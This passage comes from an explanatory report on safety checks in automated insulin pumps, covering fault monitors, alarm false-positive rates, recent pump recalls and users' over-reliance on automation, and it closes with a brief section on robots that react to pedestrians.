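| Context-aware, learned thresholds | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Context-aware, thresholds not learned | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Neural network with memory (LSTM) | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Forecast from a body model | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Medical guidelines | 0.73 | 0.41 |

The monitor with learned thresholds warned of hazards about two hours ahead on average. Yet when the researchers repeated the runs with corrections switched on, it prevented only 54 per cent of the hazards. They attribute part of the shortfall to the pump, which can't remove insulin. The monitor's corrections also caused eight new hazards, while those of a decision-tree monitor, which had many more false alarms, caused 227.

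The learned thresholds depend heavily on the patient. In the three patients with a reported comparison, thresholds learned from other patients missed 21 to 28 per cent of hazards, while those learned from the same patient missed at most 2 per cent. The monitor therefore needs examples of how dangerous faults affect the user's own body, which in practice have to come from a simulation. The simulated patients also didn't eat or exercise during the 12-hour runs, so the tests are weak evidence of how the monitor would perform in the daytime.

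The monitor received correct sensor data even when a fault corrupted the value inside the controller. In a real device, both would use the same faulty reading. Suppose true glucose is 110 mg/dL, but the sensor shows 250 and rising. If the controller cuts insulin delivery while insulin on board is low, the first rule marks the cut as unsafe. The monitor then sets delivery to the maximum rate, which makes the error worse.

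Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023), in *KnowSafe*, combined such rules with a neural network that forecasts glucose and insulin on board. During training, the network incurs a penalty for forecasts that change implausibly fast from one step to the next. If the forecast enters an unsafe range, the software calculates how much time is left:

$$D = \min\{t' : \hat{x}_{t'} \text{ is unsafe}\} - t$$

Here *t* is the present time and *x̂* is the forecast state. A planner then searches for a path back to the target range within this deadline, and the software converts the path into insulin doses that satisfy the safety rules. Insulin takes around 20 minutes to begin acting, so if glucose is forecast to fall below 70 mg/dL in 45 minutes, a change in delivery has about 25 minutes to work.

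In simulation, KnowSafe prevented 92.8 per cent of hazards, compared with 50.9 per cent for a rules-only method and 52.7 per cent for a data-only one. It missed no hazards and caused no new ones, so it predicted the remaining 7 per cent but could not prevent them. Like the earlier monitor, it relies on its sensor readings being correct or on other software having already removed the bad ones.

### GlucOS and its trusted core

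Another way to protect users is to pair a complex controller with a simple one that engineers can check thoroughly, which is called a Simplex architecture. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand et al., 2024) applies it to an open-source insulin system that runs on an iPhone. A small trusted core, the BioKernel, communicates with the sensor and pump and makes the final decision on each dose. It has to keep the user safe even if the model that predicts doses, or the software that sends commands to the pump, is faulty or malicious. The design assumes that the phone's operating system and the pump hardware are free of attacks. The core's dosing function has 25 lines of code, compared with 1,192 for the equivalent in OpenAPS.

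Every five minutes, two models each calculate an insulin rate. One is a neural network that is meant to anticipate meals. The other, the "reactive safe model", is a PID controller that responds only to glucose readings and past insulin. The core adds up the differences between the two rates over the past three hours. It uses the network's rate while the total stays within a limit, and otherwise reduces the dose to bring the total back to that limit.

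The limit rests on the idea that all correct algorithms deliver the same total insulin over a long enough period and differ only in timing. The network may therefore deliver up to three hours of background insulin in advance. If the expected meal doesn't come, the body's own glucose should gradually use up the extra insulin.

For the reference adult, three hours of background insulin is 3 units. Suppose the network gives all 3 units at once for a meal that never comes, and the pump then stays off for three hours. The total is correct, but earlier background insulin is still acting. With the straight-line curve over four hours, about 4.1 units act during those three hours instead of the 3 the body needs. Glucose falls from 110 to 54 mg/dL before it recovers. Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong prediction can cause low glucose even with the limit in place.

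The researchers tested the limit on 21 virtual patients by multiplying the network's doses by ten. Without the limit, the patients' glucose was below 70 mg/dL all the time. With it, their glucose was in range 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 88.4 per cent when the network dosed correctly. The paper's stated goal was to keep time below 70 mg/dL under 4 per cent, but the paper reports only time in range for the test with the limit, so readers can't tell whether the system met the goal.

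The limit also restricts a network that works properly:

| Time in range | Safe model alone | Network alone | Network with limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88.3% | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| Adolescents | 82.0% | 85.2% | 82.4% |
| Children | 77.3% | 86.6% | 85.4% |

Adults and children keep most of the network's benefit, but adolescents lose almost all of it.

The core also checks the pump driver, the 14,500 lines of software that translate a dose into signals for the pump. If the driver sent a 3-unit command twice, the pump would deliver 6 units. The core compares each outgoing signal with the dose it ordered, and if they don't match, it blocks further commands and hands control to the user. If the driver drops an order to cancel a dose, the core sends the cancellation itself. In a test with a pump attached to a stuffed animal, the researchers altered the driver to add, drop and change commands,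 and the core detected every alteration. During a week of normal use by one person, it raised no false alarms.

Another check, the "biological invariant", compares the actual change in glucose with the change the core calculates from past insulin. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL an hour faster than calculated, the core stops insulin. If the difference lasts more than two hours, the core alerts the user and switches to manual control. In 90 days of one person's data, the check was triggered about 1,600 times, or 9 per cent of the time, but never for longer than 65 minutes. The researchers examined one week in detail and found that exercise had caused all five episodes that lasted at least half an hour.

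None of these checks reliably detects a bad sensor. Venugopalan and colleagues assume that the sensor works. A falsely high reading makes the safe model output a higher dose, and the limit applies only to the gap between the two models. The biological invariant uses changes in glucose, so a constant offset of 30 mg/dL cancels out. A sudden false low, which can happen when someone sleeps on the sensor, can trigger the invariant and stop insulin unnecessarily.

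To verify the code that delivers insulin, the researchers rewrote it in Dafny, a programming language with tools for checking proofs. They found nine bugs, all outside the core algorithms, in places such as the user settings. They then translated the corrected code back by hand, so the proofs apply directly only to the Dafny version. The proof about true glucose also assumes that sensor errors stay within the manufacturer's published bounds. A defective sensor, such as those in the FreeStyle Libre 3 recall, could exceed those bounds.

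There is little evidence from real use, and only one person has used the whole system. In one week with the network, his time in range was 97.2 per cent, compared with 96.3 per cent with the safe model alone, a gain of 13 minutes a day. For 27 per cent of the time, the core used the safe model's rate instead of the network's. Six students used only the alerts, which extrapolate 15 minutes ahead from the last 20 minutes of readings. Over two months, their time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.7 to 1.6 per cent. There was no comparison group, so it's unclear how much of the drop was due to the alerts and how much to the extra attention that comes with being in a study.

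### How a pump infers a blockage

Most pumps do not measure whether insulin reaches the body. A motor pushes a plunger, and the pump measures the resistance to the plunger, for example through a force sensor or the motor's electric current. If the tube is blocked, pressure builds until it crosses the alarm limit.

A blockage takes time to set off the alarm because the tube and reservoir stretch slightly. Suppose they can hold an extra 1.5 units before the alarm sounds. At the reference adult's background rate of 1 unit an hour, the alarm would sound after 90 minutes. At a small child's rate of 0.2 units an hour, it would take seven and a half hours. A 6-unit meal dose would set off the alarm before it finished. If the blockage then clears suddenly, the stored 1.5 units may enter the body at once and lower the adult's glucose by 75 mg/dL.

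A lower alarm limit detects blockages sooner but also raises more false alarms, for instance when the plunger sticks or someone briefly lies on the tube. A leak triggers no alarm, because insulin escapes through the hole without much resistance and the pressure looks normal. Engineers call a failure that triggers no alarm a silent fault.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate alarm is usually wrong if the fault it detects is rare. The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe any particular pump. Suppose a device checks for a blockage every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and 0.05 per cent of checks raise a false alarm. If a true blockage occurs once every 60 days, the number of false alarms for each true blockage is

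$$288 \times 0.0005 \times 60 \approx 8.6$$

When nothing is wrong, 99.95 per cent of checks produce no alarm, but the user still gets a false alarm about once a week. Even if the device detects every blockage, only about one alarm in ten is real. To get down to one false alarm per blockage, the designer would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about 0.006 per cent per check.

Requiring two positive checks in a row would reduce false alarms, but it would also delay every genuine alarm by five minutes. If false alarms were independent, two in a row would occur by chance only about once in 38 years. The real improvement would be much smaller because a sticky plunger can affect many checks in a row.

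The context-aware monitor shows the same effect. Its false-alarm rate was about 1 per cent or lower on individual five-minute checks, but it raised a false alarm in 10 to 12 per cent of the simulated runs that had no hazard. Users who get many false alarms may start to ignore all alarms, including real ones.

### Leaks without an alarm

In 2026 Insulet issued two corrections for its Omnipod pods, small disposable pumps that stick to the skin. The first, on March 12, covered certain Omnipod 5 pods in the United States because a tear in the internal tubing could let insulin leak inside the pod. Daily Hornet's *Insulet Recalls Omnipod 5 Insulin Pumps After 18 Serious Injuries Reported* gives an initial count of 18 serious injuries, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), and no deaths.

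The second correction, in May, covered about 7 million pods across three Omnipod models. Around 60 per cent of them had already been used or had expired. The thin tube that carries insulin from these pods into the body could tear just above the skin. Insulet counted 24 serious adverse events worldwide and no deaths. This count is separate from the March figure because the defect was different.

Users might notice wet skin or the smell of insulin, but Insulet warned that they might also not notice the leak. If half of the reference adult's background insulin leaked out, the missing 0.5 units an hour would raise glucose by about 25 mg/dL an hour once the shortage took full effect. The closed loop would respond by giving more insulin, and half of that would leak out too, but the software would still count all of it as insulin on board. A dose limit could then stop further increases because the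 recorded amount is high, even though the person has too little insulin.

### Alarms without a blockage

Tandem's Mobi pump had the opposite fault. Some of these pumps gave a blockage alarm when insulin was flowing normally, then suspended delivery until the user acknowledged the alarm and resumed treatment. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), a summary of the agency's recall notice, reports 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem as of October 28, 2026. The FDA classified this recall as Class I, as it did the Libre 3 sensor recall. Tandem told customers to stop using the affected pumps and issued new instructions for the others.

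The injury counts do not show that false alarms are 50 times as dangerous as the leaks in the May correction. The Mobi is a reusable pump, while a pod lasts about three days, so the number of devices is a poor measure of how many people were exposed or for how long. People may also be less likely to report an injury from a leak, because a leak may leave no obvious sign, while a false alarm draws attention to the pump.

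An earlier fault in the Mobi came from a check on its alarm system. The pump vibrates to alert the user, and according to an FDA notice, its software monitors the vibration motor's electric current. A software error made it report a motor failure when there was none. Fierce Biotech's *Tandem Diabetes issues software device correction for insulin pump malfunction* reports that the resulting malfunction could stop insulin delivery and disconnect the pump from the glucose sensor. More than 17,700 pumps had the affected software, and by early November 2025 Tandem had received four reports of serious injuries. Stopping insulin was probably more dangerous than the motor failure the check was meant to detect, because losing vibration alone would have left the user with a working pump and audible alarms.

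Other pumps have had alarm failures. Recall Atlas' *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump recall (Nov 2026)* (2026), which automatically copies FDA entries, lists a 2025 recall of t:slim X2 pumps whose speakers could fail. The malfunction silenced the audible alerts and also stopped insulin delivery, so users could lose treatment without hearing a warning.

### When stopping insulin is dangerous

Suspension protects someone whose glucose is falling because too much insulin is active. If the same pump stops because of a false blockage alarm, the person may have no excess insulin. Suppose the reference adult goes to sleep at 110 mg/dL with only background insulin active, and a false alarm stops the pump at midnight. With the straight-line curve over four hours, the insulin on board and glucose change as follows:

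| Time | Insulin on board | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight | 2 units | 110 mg/dL |
| 1 a.m. | 1.1 units | 116 |
| 2 a.m. | 0.5 units | 135 |
| 4 a.m. | none | 210 |
| 6 a.m. | none | 310 |

An hour's interruption in insulin delivery has little effect at first, but the missing unit eventually raises glucose by 50 mg/dL if nobody replaces it. By four in the morning, the body has no insulin left and the risk of DKA is growing. The glucose values are rough because the straight-line rule ignores factors such as glucose lost through the kidneys, but this doesn't change when the insulin runs out. Restarting the pump doesn't help immediately because new insulin takes time to act.

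A safer response would depend on why the pump stopped. When glucose is low, a short suspension is usually right, and the software can restart delivery once glucose recovers. When glucose is high and little insulin is on board, Venugopalan and colleagues warn that stopping can be dangerous. If the pump suspects a blockage, it could try a small dose and check the pressure again before suspending delivery for hours. This would help with brief false alarms, but if the tube is blocked, only a person can replace it.

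## How users come to trust a device and stop checking it

Users of an automatic insulin device have to replace a blocked tube and do the fingerstick test that can reveal a faulty sensor. Those who trust the device check it less often. This frees them from much of the daily work of diabetes, but they may miss faults that the software cannot detect.

### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behavior, such as leaving the dosing to the device. Trust and reliance usually go together, but people may trust a machine and still not use it, for example because switching it on takes too much effort.

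Relying on a device is justified when it is reliable enough for the situation, given the harm a mistake could do and the effort of checking. Over-reliance means trusting the device more than its reliability in that situation warrants. People can also trust a device too little and leave a useful function switched off, which Parasuraman and Riley call disuse in *Humans and Automation* (1997).

Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Ideally, it also changes when the machine's capability changes and differs between functions. An insulin user with well-calibrated trust might ignore the device on a quiet night but watch it closely while running. They would also be more careful with a new sensor, since the Libre sensors in the accuracy study described earlier had larger errors on their first day.

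Over-reliance can lead to complacency, where users check too little and miss a failure, and to automation bias, where they follow a machine's output instead of their own judgement. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link complacency to cases where the automation gives no advice and automation bias to cases where its advice is wrong. A user who overlooks a leak because no alarm sounded is complacent. A user who feels the symptoms of high glucose but eats sugar because the sensor reads 68 mg/dL shows automation bias.

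Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the task. It makes the other problems worse, because a user who can no longer estimate a dose is less able to recognise a wrong one.

### Why people monitor machines badly

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the problem and uses examples from industrial plants and cockpits. Designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to supervise the automation and take over when it fails.

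According to Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Operators who take over are also out of practice, and because something unusual has gone wrong, the task needs more skill than normal. They also lack a current picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to build that picture.

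When an alarm wakes an insulin user at three in the morning, they are in a similar position. They have to work out how much insulin is active, whether it reached the body and whether the sensor is right, and they may have to calculate a dose for the first time in months.

Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a quarter of the insulin leaks out of a pump. The closed loop can keep glucose normal by delivering a third more, so the user has no reason to inspect the pump. If the leak then grows beyond what the pump can replace, glucose rises with little warning.

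Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people catch a machine's failures. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed fuel while an automatic system watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the system missed. The share of malfunctions the system detected either stayed constant, at a high or a low level, or switched between the two levels every ten minutes.

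After about 20 minutes, participants caught substantially fewer failures when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it changed. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently, whatever the system's reliability. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on competing tasks and on constant reliability, even when that reliability was low.

Participants monitored efficiently in the single-task condition, which seems to conflict with Bainbridge's half-hour limit, but failures were probably much more frequent in the simulation than in a real plant. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed later experiments and also concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for attention. They found it in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it.

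Insulin users always have other things to do, and their devices can behave consistently for weeks. However, unlike the participants in the simulation, insulin users can feel some failures in their bodies and have much more to lose. The experiment makes complacency among insulin users plausible but can't show how common it is.

### From constant checking to occasional glances

Lawton, Blackburn and colleagues (2019), in *Participants' Experiences of, and Views About, Daytime Use*, interviewed 24 people in Britain (ten adults, five adolescents and nine parents) before they started using a hybrid closed loop and again three months later. Before the trial, participants expected to check glucose often at first and to override or disconnect the system if they had doubts. One parent planned not to let their son out of sight.

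At the second interview, participants described a probation period that typically lasted several weeks. One adult looked at the graphs about every five minutes in the first week, and less often but still frequently after that. Participants trusted the system more as they saw it respond to high and low glucose faster than they could. Some trusted it only once they knew that it learned from the previous few days, which explained why it did badly on holidays and other unusual days.

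Most participants had expected to hand over control, but only a minority did. The others kept watching the readings and helped when they had information the software lacked. One man who saw his glucose rise after eating a cake he had not entered used the dose calculator to give himself a correction. These interviews are evidence that trust does not always lead to neglect. But Lawton and colleagues describe their participants as educated and highly motivated, and six of the 15 with diabetes had used a closed loop in an earlier trial. Three months may also be too short for attention to fade.

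Users do seem to stop one specific check, the fingerstick reading. For *User experiences during the transition to calibration-free sensors with remote monitoring* (2023), Sehgal, De Bock and colleagues interviewed 15 closed-loop users in New Zealand, aged 7 to 65, before and after they switched from a sensor that needed regular fingerstick calibration to one that did not. At the second interview, all 15 said they trusted the new sensor to be accurate, and many felt confident enough to leave their fingerstick kit at home. The interviewer belonged to the trial team, which may have encouraged favorable answers.

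Participants trusted the new sensors' readings even though many sensors failed early. Seven participants complained at the first interview that sensors did not last the full seven days, and nine did at the second. Users can easily notice and replace a dead sensor, but one that always reads 30 mg/dL too low looks normal. They would have to check it with the fingerstick kit at home to find the error.

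A few good weeks also say little about rare faults. If a fault occurs on a share *p* of days, independently of other days, the chance of seeing none in *n* days is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If the chance of a fault on any given day is about 13 per cent, the chance of seeing none in 21 days is 5 per cent. After three weeks without a fault, the user can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that faults occur less often than about once a week. After 90 days, the limit is about once a month. Even these limits assume that the user would have noticed any fault, and users don't notice silent ones.

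### Forgotten tasks and lost skills

*The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* (Nefs, 2022) reviews how people live with these devices. Many users value the device as a backup when they miscount carbohydrate or miss a meal dose. But relying heavily on the algorithm can lead them to forget key tasks, lose skill in carbohydrate counting and eat less healthily, with more snacks and larger portions. Some users worry about having to manage their glucose alone if the system breaks down. Much of this evidence comes from interviews, which can show that these problems and benefits occur but not how often.

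A fully closed loop removes the need to count carbohydrates. For *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults* (2024), Lakshman, Hartnell and colleagues interviewed 11 of the 26 participants in a randomised crossover trial. Each participant spent eight weeks on a fully closed loop with very fast insulin and eight weeks on their usual pump with a glucose sensor. The researchers told them not to announce meals or dose for meals during the fully closed-loop period.

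All 11 came to trust the system, most after an adjustment period of a few days to two weeks. One man carried his usual pump as a backup for the first couple of weeks. He also tested the algorithm by eating half a cake and a packet of biscuits with a carton of orange juice. Several participants compared the eight weeks to a holiday from diabetes and found meals easier, especially in restaurants. Of the 18 participants who answered a questionnaire, 16 said they spent less time managing their diabetes. However, scores on standard questionnaires did not change significantly for diabetes distress or for confidence about handling low glucose.

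Some participants snacked more. One said he chose more junk food because he no longer had to think about each meal. At the end of the trial, most struggled to go back to counting carbohydrates and taking meal doses, but almost all of them regained the skill within a few days. One man still sometimes forgot his meal doses several months later.

His difficulty sounds more like a lost habit than a lost skill, because he had to remember the dose rather than relearn how to calculate it. Lakshman and colleagues did not report testing carbohydrate counting before and after the trial, so participants may have become less accurate without noticing. The participants had also lived with diabetes for 20 years on average and had used the automatic system for only two months. A child who starts on a closed loop soon after diagnosis may never learn the skill. Bainbridge raised the same concern about industry,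 where former manual operators supervised the first automated plants but their successors would lack their skills.

Direct measurements of deskilling come from another field of medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.

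If the software caused the whole drop, about one patient in 17 had an adenoma that doctors would have found before but missed when working without it. But the study was observational, and other things may have changed between the two periods. The centres did many more colonoscopies after the software arrived, so doctors may have been more hurried or tired. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. Doctors may have searched less carefully when the software was off, which would be a change in attention rather than ability. The result supports the general concern, but insulin users rely on different skills, so it does not predict how much their carbohydrate counting would suffer.

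### Users who override the device or turn it off

Many people instead trust the device too little. Nefs reports that up to a third of users of one first-generation system stopped using its algorithm within three to six months. In some samples, particularly of younger people, average use fell to 50 per cent by six months. In a study of 32 adults at an urban US hospital, 31 per cent never switched on the automatic mode.

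People stop using automated insulin systems because of cost, supply problems, discomfort, alarms or disappointing results, as well as distrust. Among 874 people who used or were starting an open-source system they had built themselves, 5 per cent reported stopping within a year. Those who stopped had somewhat less trust in the system. People who build their own device are probably more motivated than the average patient and understand it better, so their low dropout rate may not apply to commercial products.

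Other users stay in automatic mode but trick the algorithm. They enter carbohydrate they have not eaten so that the pump delivers extra insulin. Nefs suspects that this is more common than clinicians realise, because many users hesitate to admit it. Suppose the reference adult's glucose is 210 mg/dL, the target is 110 and no earlier insulin is active. The correct dose is 2 units. If the user also enters 20 g of imaginary carbohydrate, the formula gives

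20 ÷ 10 + (210 − 110) ÷ 50 = 4 units.

The straight-line rule then predicts a fall of 200 mg/dL, to a fatal level of 10. The loop can cut background insulin, as it can after an overcounted meal, but the cut takes effect late. The false entry also corrupts the device's records. An algorithm that learns from meals would record a sharp fall in glucose after 20 g of carbohydrate. It might then give too little insulin for the next real meal, which would give the user another reason to distrust it.

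The man who corrected for his cake handled the same frustration more safely, because he entered what he had eaten and used the dose calculator, which subtracts insulin still active from earlier doses.

Other interventions fail because the user and the algorithm respond to the same reading. One parent in Lawton and colleagues' study kept intervening whenever low glucose seemed likely, and found that glucose control improved after they stopped. Some people also restrict carbohydrate or physical activity to increase their time in range. This can produce excellent figures, but it takes away the freedom the device was meant to provide.

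However, users can have good reason to distrust a device. For *Toward Diabetes Device Development That Is Mindful to the Needs*, Brew-Sam, Parkinson and colleagues (2023) held 16 interviews in Australia with people aged 12 to 17 and their parents, who reported inaccurate sensors and technical failures in both sensors and pumps. For *Obviously, Nothing’s Gonna Happen in Five Minutes*, Xu, Jost and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 Control-IQ users aged 15 to 25 and found that they also used information from outside the device to track their condition.

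According to Nefs, people whose glucose was poorly controlled before they got a closed-loop system described adapting to it fairly easily, while those with better control and higher standards found it especially hard to let the device take over. If this pattern is general, the people best able to catch the device's errors are also the most likely to interfere when it is right. People who had poor control beforehand gain the most from the device and may be the least prepared for it to fail.

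### How false alarms teach users to ignore real ones

Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Most alarms for a rare fault can be false, as in the earlier blockage example.

Users learn this from experience. Suppose someone starts out thinking that an alarm is as likely to be real as false, and gives this first guess the weight of two past alarms, one of each kind. After *n* false alarms in a row, their estimate that the next one is real is

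$$\frac{1}{n+2}.$$

After eight false alarms, the user puts the chance that the next alarm is real at 10 per cent. That estimate can be accurate and still lead to harm, because the one real alarm in ten sounds the same as the false ones.

Three of the 15 participants Sehgal and colleagues interviewed described alarm fatigue while using the old sensor, and another two had adjusted alarms to protect their sleep. After switching sensors, several noticed fewer alarms, but one mother still suspected that her daughter ignored high-glucose alerts at school. The interviews did not measure how many real alarms users missed.

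A more sensitive alarm can protect users less if its false alarms lead them to ignore it. Suppose an alarm detects 99 per cent of blockages, but the user responds to only 40 per cent of alarms. The user then responds to about 40 per cent of blockages. If a less sensitive alarm detects 90 per cent of blockages but gives so few false alarms that the user responds 80 per cent of the time, the user responds to 72 per cent of blockages. These response rates are invented, and a designer would need to measure the real ones in daily use before choosing a setting.

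### When a more reliable device leaves more faults uncaught

The same calculation applies to silent faults. If a device has *F* silent faults over some period and users catch a share *c* of them, the number that nobody catches is

$$U = F\,(1-c).$$

Suppose an older device has 100 silent faults among its users in a year, and the users catch 90 per cent. A new version halves the number of faults. Whether it is safer depends on how users respond:

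| Device and users | Silent faults | Share caught | Uncaught faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old device, watchful users | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| New device, equally watchful users | 50 | 90% | 5 |
| New device, somewhat less watchful users | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| New device, relaxed users | 50 | 50% | 25 |

If users relax so much that they catch only half of the faults, uncaught faults rise to 2.5 times the old number. To match the old device, the manufacturer would then have to reduce faults by 80 per cent, from 100 a year to 20.

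These figures are illustrative, and it is unclear what share of silent faults insulin users catch in practice. But the figures show that the number of faults in a device is a poor measure of its safety. The new version would look twice as good on a test bench, because no user is present.

Ordinary episodes of low glucose also cause harm, not just uncaught faults. Suppose the new device prevents 400 of these episodes a year in the same group. Fifteen more uncaught faults could be acceptable if most of them caused a few hours of high glucose, but not if several led to DKA. A presentation hosted by NASA describes the same pattern for automation in general, where more automation brings larger benefits when it works and larger problems when it fails.

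### The case for checking less

Some people would object that checking less is not a defect. People buy an automatic device so that they can think about something else. One parent in Lawton and colleagues' study said that, as a single mother with a job, she could not monitor her child's glucose every minute, but the device could.

Checking less can be rational even for someone who cares only about their health, because attention is limited. A check is worth doing if

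$$p \times B > k,$$

where *p* is the probability that the device is wrong, *B* is the benefit of finding out and *k* is the cost of the check. Suppose a fingerstick costs one minute, and finding a faulty sensor is worth 500 minutes to the user. If the probability of a fault on an ordinary day is 0.1 per cent, the test is worth half a minute, so it does not pay. If glucose readings have failed to fall after a correction and the probability of a sensor error has risen to 7 per cent, as in the earlier example, the test is worth 35 minutes.

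This supports checking when something looks odd rather than all the time. But the result depends on *B*, and people will disagree about how many minutes it is worth spending to avoid a small risk of death. If catching the fault were worth 5,000 minutes, the daily test would be worth doing too. Users also have no good way to estimate *p* for faults they can't see, and they may notice something odd too late.

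Average glucose results give users a reason to rely on AID systems. Nefs reports that trials and real-world studies generally find less hypoglycemia with these systems, and average time in range of 65 to 75 per cent. People who use the algorithm more tend to have better results, although consistent users may differ in other ways. In the trial that Lakshman and colleagues studied, the fully closed loop improved glucose without increasing hypoglycemia, but all the participants had poor control beforehand. Lawton and colleagues cite clinical studies in which a closed loop partly compensated for meal doses that adolescents had missed or underestimated. The device can therefore reduce the harm from a forgotten dose, even if it also leads users to forget more often.

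The results for severe events are less favorable. In 2025 Beate Karges and colleagues published a registry study of almost 14,000 people aged 2 to 20 with type 1 diabetes, mainly in Germany. Closed-loop users had about 1.7 cases of diabetic ketoacidosis per 100 patient-years, compared with about 1.0 among people whose pump did not adjust itself. The rate of severe hypoglycemia did not differ significantly between the two groups, but hypoglycemic coma was less common among closed-loop users.

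The higher DKA rate is consistent with closed-loop users noticing failed infusion sites later, or with the algorithm hiding the early rise in glucose. But the study did not randomize patients, and doctors may have prescribed closed loops more often to young people who were already at higher risk of DKA. The study also did not measure how often users checked their devices. The excess of about 0.8 cases per 100 patient-years, calculated from the unrounded rates, is a reason to study user behavior but does not prove over-reliance.

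### What could keep users alert

There is little reason to expect training to cure over-reliance, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Education may do more to reduce excessive interference by users. Several of Lawton and colleagues' participants stopped overriding the system once they understood how it learned, and some retained advice better when it came during the first month of use than in a single session at the start. Bainbridge recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies, because people cannot practise responding to faults that designers have not foreseen. For insulin users, one such strategy is to do a fingerstick and ketone test when high readings persist.

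Prompts can require users to check a device. The old calibration reminders in Sehgal and colleagues' study did this by making users do a fingerstick to keep the sensor running. But seven of 15 participants said that calibration disrupted their plans, and Sehgal and colleagues cite a study in which calibration problems contributed to 60 per cent of decisions to abandon a hybrid closed loop. A required check can do more harm than good if it leads people to stop using a device that benefits them.

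A prompt that appears only when the readings look suspicious would interrupt users less. If the device prompted the user for a fingerstick whenever the probability of a sensor error reached 7 per cent, about one test in 14 would find a fault, compared with one in 1,000 for a daily test when that probability is 0.1 per cent. But this works only for faults that leave some trace in the data. A constant offset may leave none, so an occasional routine fingerstick would still be useful.

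Practice could preserve manual skills. Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator if that is impractical. An insulin user could switch to manual mode for a day, but their glucose control would be worse. It would be safer to estimate a meal's carbohydrates and dose on paper while the loop keeps running, then compare the estimate with a reliable count. The quick recovery in Lakshman and colleagues' study suggests that experienced adults need little of this practice after two months. The study provides no evidence about people who have never dosed by hand, who probably need it most. Bainbridge advises against making the automation fail on purpose to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it.

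A better display might bring users' trust closer to the device's reliability. Participants in Lawton and colleagues' study valued graphs that let them see what the algorithm was doing, and the presentation hosted by NASA proposes such transparency as a way to reduce the harm from failures while keeping the benefits of automation. An insulin device could also show its uncertainty, for example as "100 mg/dL, probably between 80 and 120". This evidence does not show whether insulin users would act on such a range. The range can also be wrong when it matters most. If the sensor had a constant offset, as in the earlier filter example, the display would show a narrow range that misses the true value.

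Showing how much insulin the device is using to keep glucose steady may be more useful. Bainbridge argues that automatic systems should fail obviously and should monitor for unusual changes in the process. If a pump has delivered a third more insulin than usual for several hours just to keep glucose steady, it could alert the user, who could check the tube for a leak before it gets worse. But illness and stress also raise insulin needs, so this alert would produce false alarms too.

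Remote monitoring lets relatives follow a user's glucose. In Sehgal and colleagues' study, all five children and adolescents turned it on, while adults used it less, and those who used it felt safer. A parent can respond to an alarm that a teenager sleeps through or ignores. But the parent sees the same sensor reading, so a false value misleads both of them, and each may assume that the other is paying attention. Parasuraman and Manzey note that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. Remote monitoring also moves some of the burden to the family, as it did for the boy whose caregivers had to intervene on 12 of 14 nights.

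Manufacturers could instead remove the tasks that people forget. With a fully closed loop, nobody can miss a meal dose or enter the wrong amount of carbohydrate. Most participants in Lakshman and colleagues' study welcomed this, and four of the five who later moved to a hybrid system preferred the fully closed loop. But two participants wanted the option to tell the system about a large or sugary meal, because their glucose still rose too much after eating.

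Removing meal announcements also removes information that could help detect other faults. In a hybrid loop, a steep rise in glucose without an announced meal can mean the infusion site has failed. In a fully closed loop, every meal is unannounced, so such a rise gives the user little reason to suspect the site, and the software little basis for flagging it, until the extra insulin fails to lower glucose. The user still has to replace the infusion set, possibly after months of not needing to think about insulin.

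## Robots and vehicles that act on sensor input

Robots and self-driving cars, like insulin devices, are hard to verify because of random disturbances, missing measurements and inattentive users. But robots move among people who react to them, their cameras have to recognise objects as well as measure distances, and they can often avoid harm by stopping.

### People who react to the machine

A pedestrian watches an approaching robot and changes course within a second, and people who learn that it always stops may start to walk in front of it. Data that engineers collected before the robot arrived then no longer describe the people it meets. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) lists changes caused by the machine itself among the reasons designers can't anticipate everything it will face. The carbohydrate in a meal doesn't depend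 on what an insulin pump does next, though users do adapt to the device over weeks, for example by snacking more.

A robot designed to avoid everywhere a person could go may be unable to move. Suppose a person near a delivery robot could walk in any direction at 1.5 metres per second. Within three seconds, they could be anywhere in a circle 9 metres across. If the pavement is 3 metres wide, the robot can't pass without entering that circle, although the person would probably step aside. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. A robot designed to rely on people making way can get through, but its safety proof then depends on a model of how people behave.

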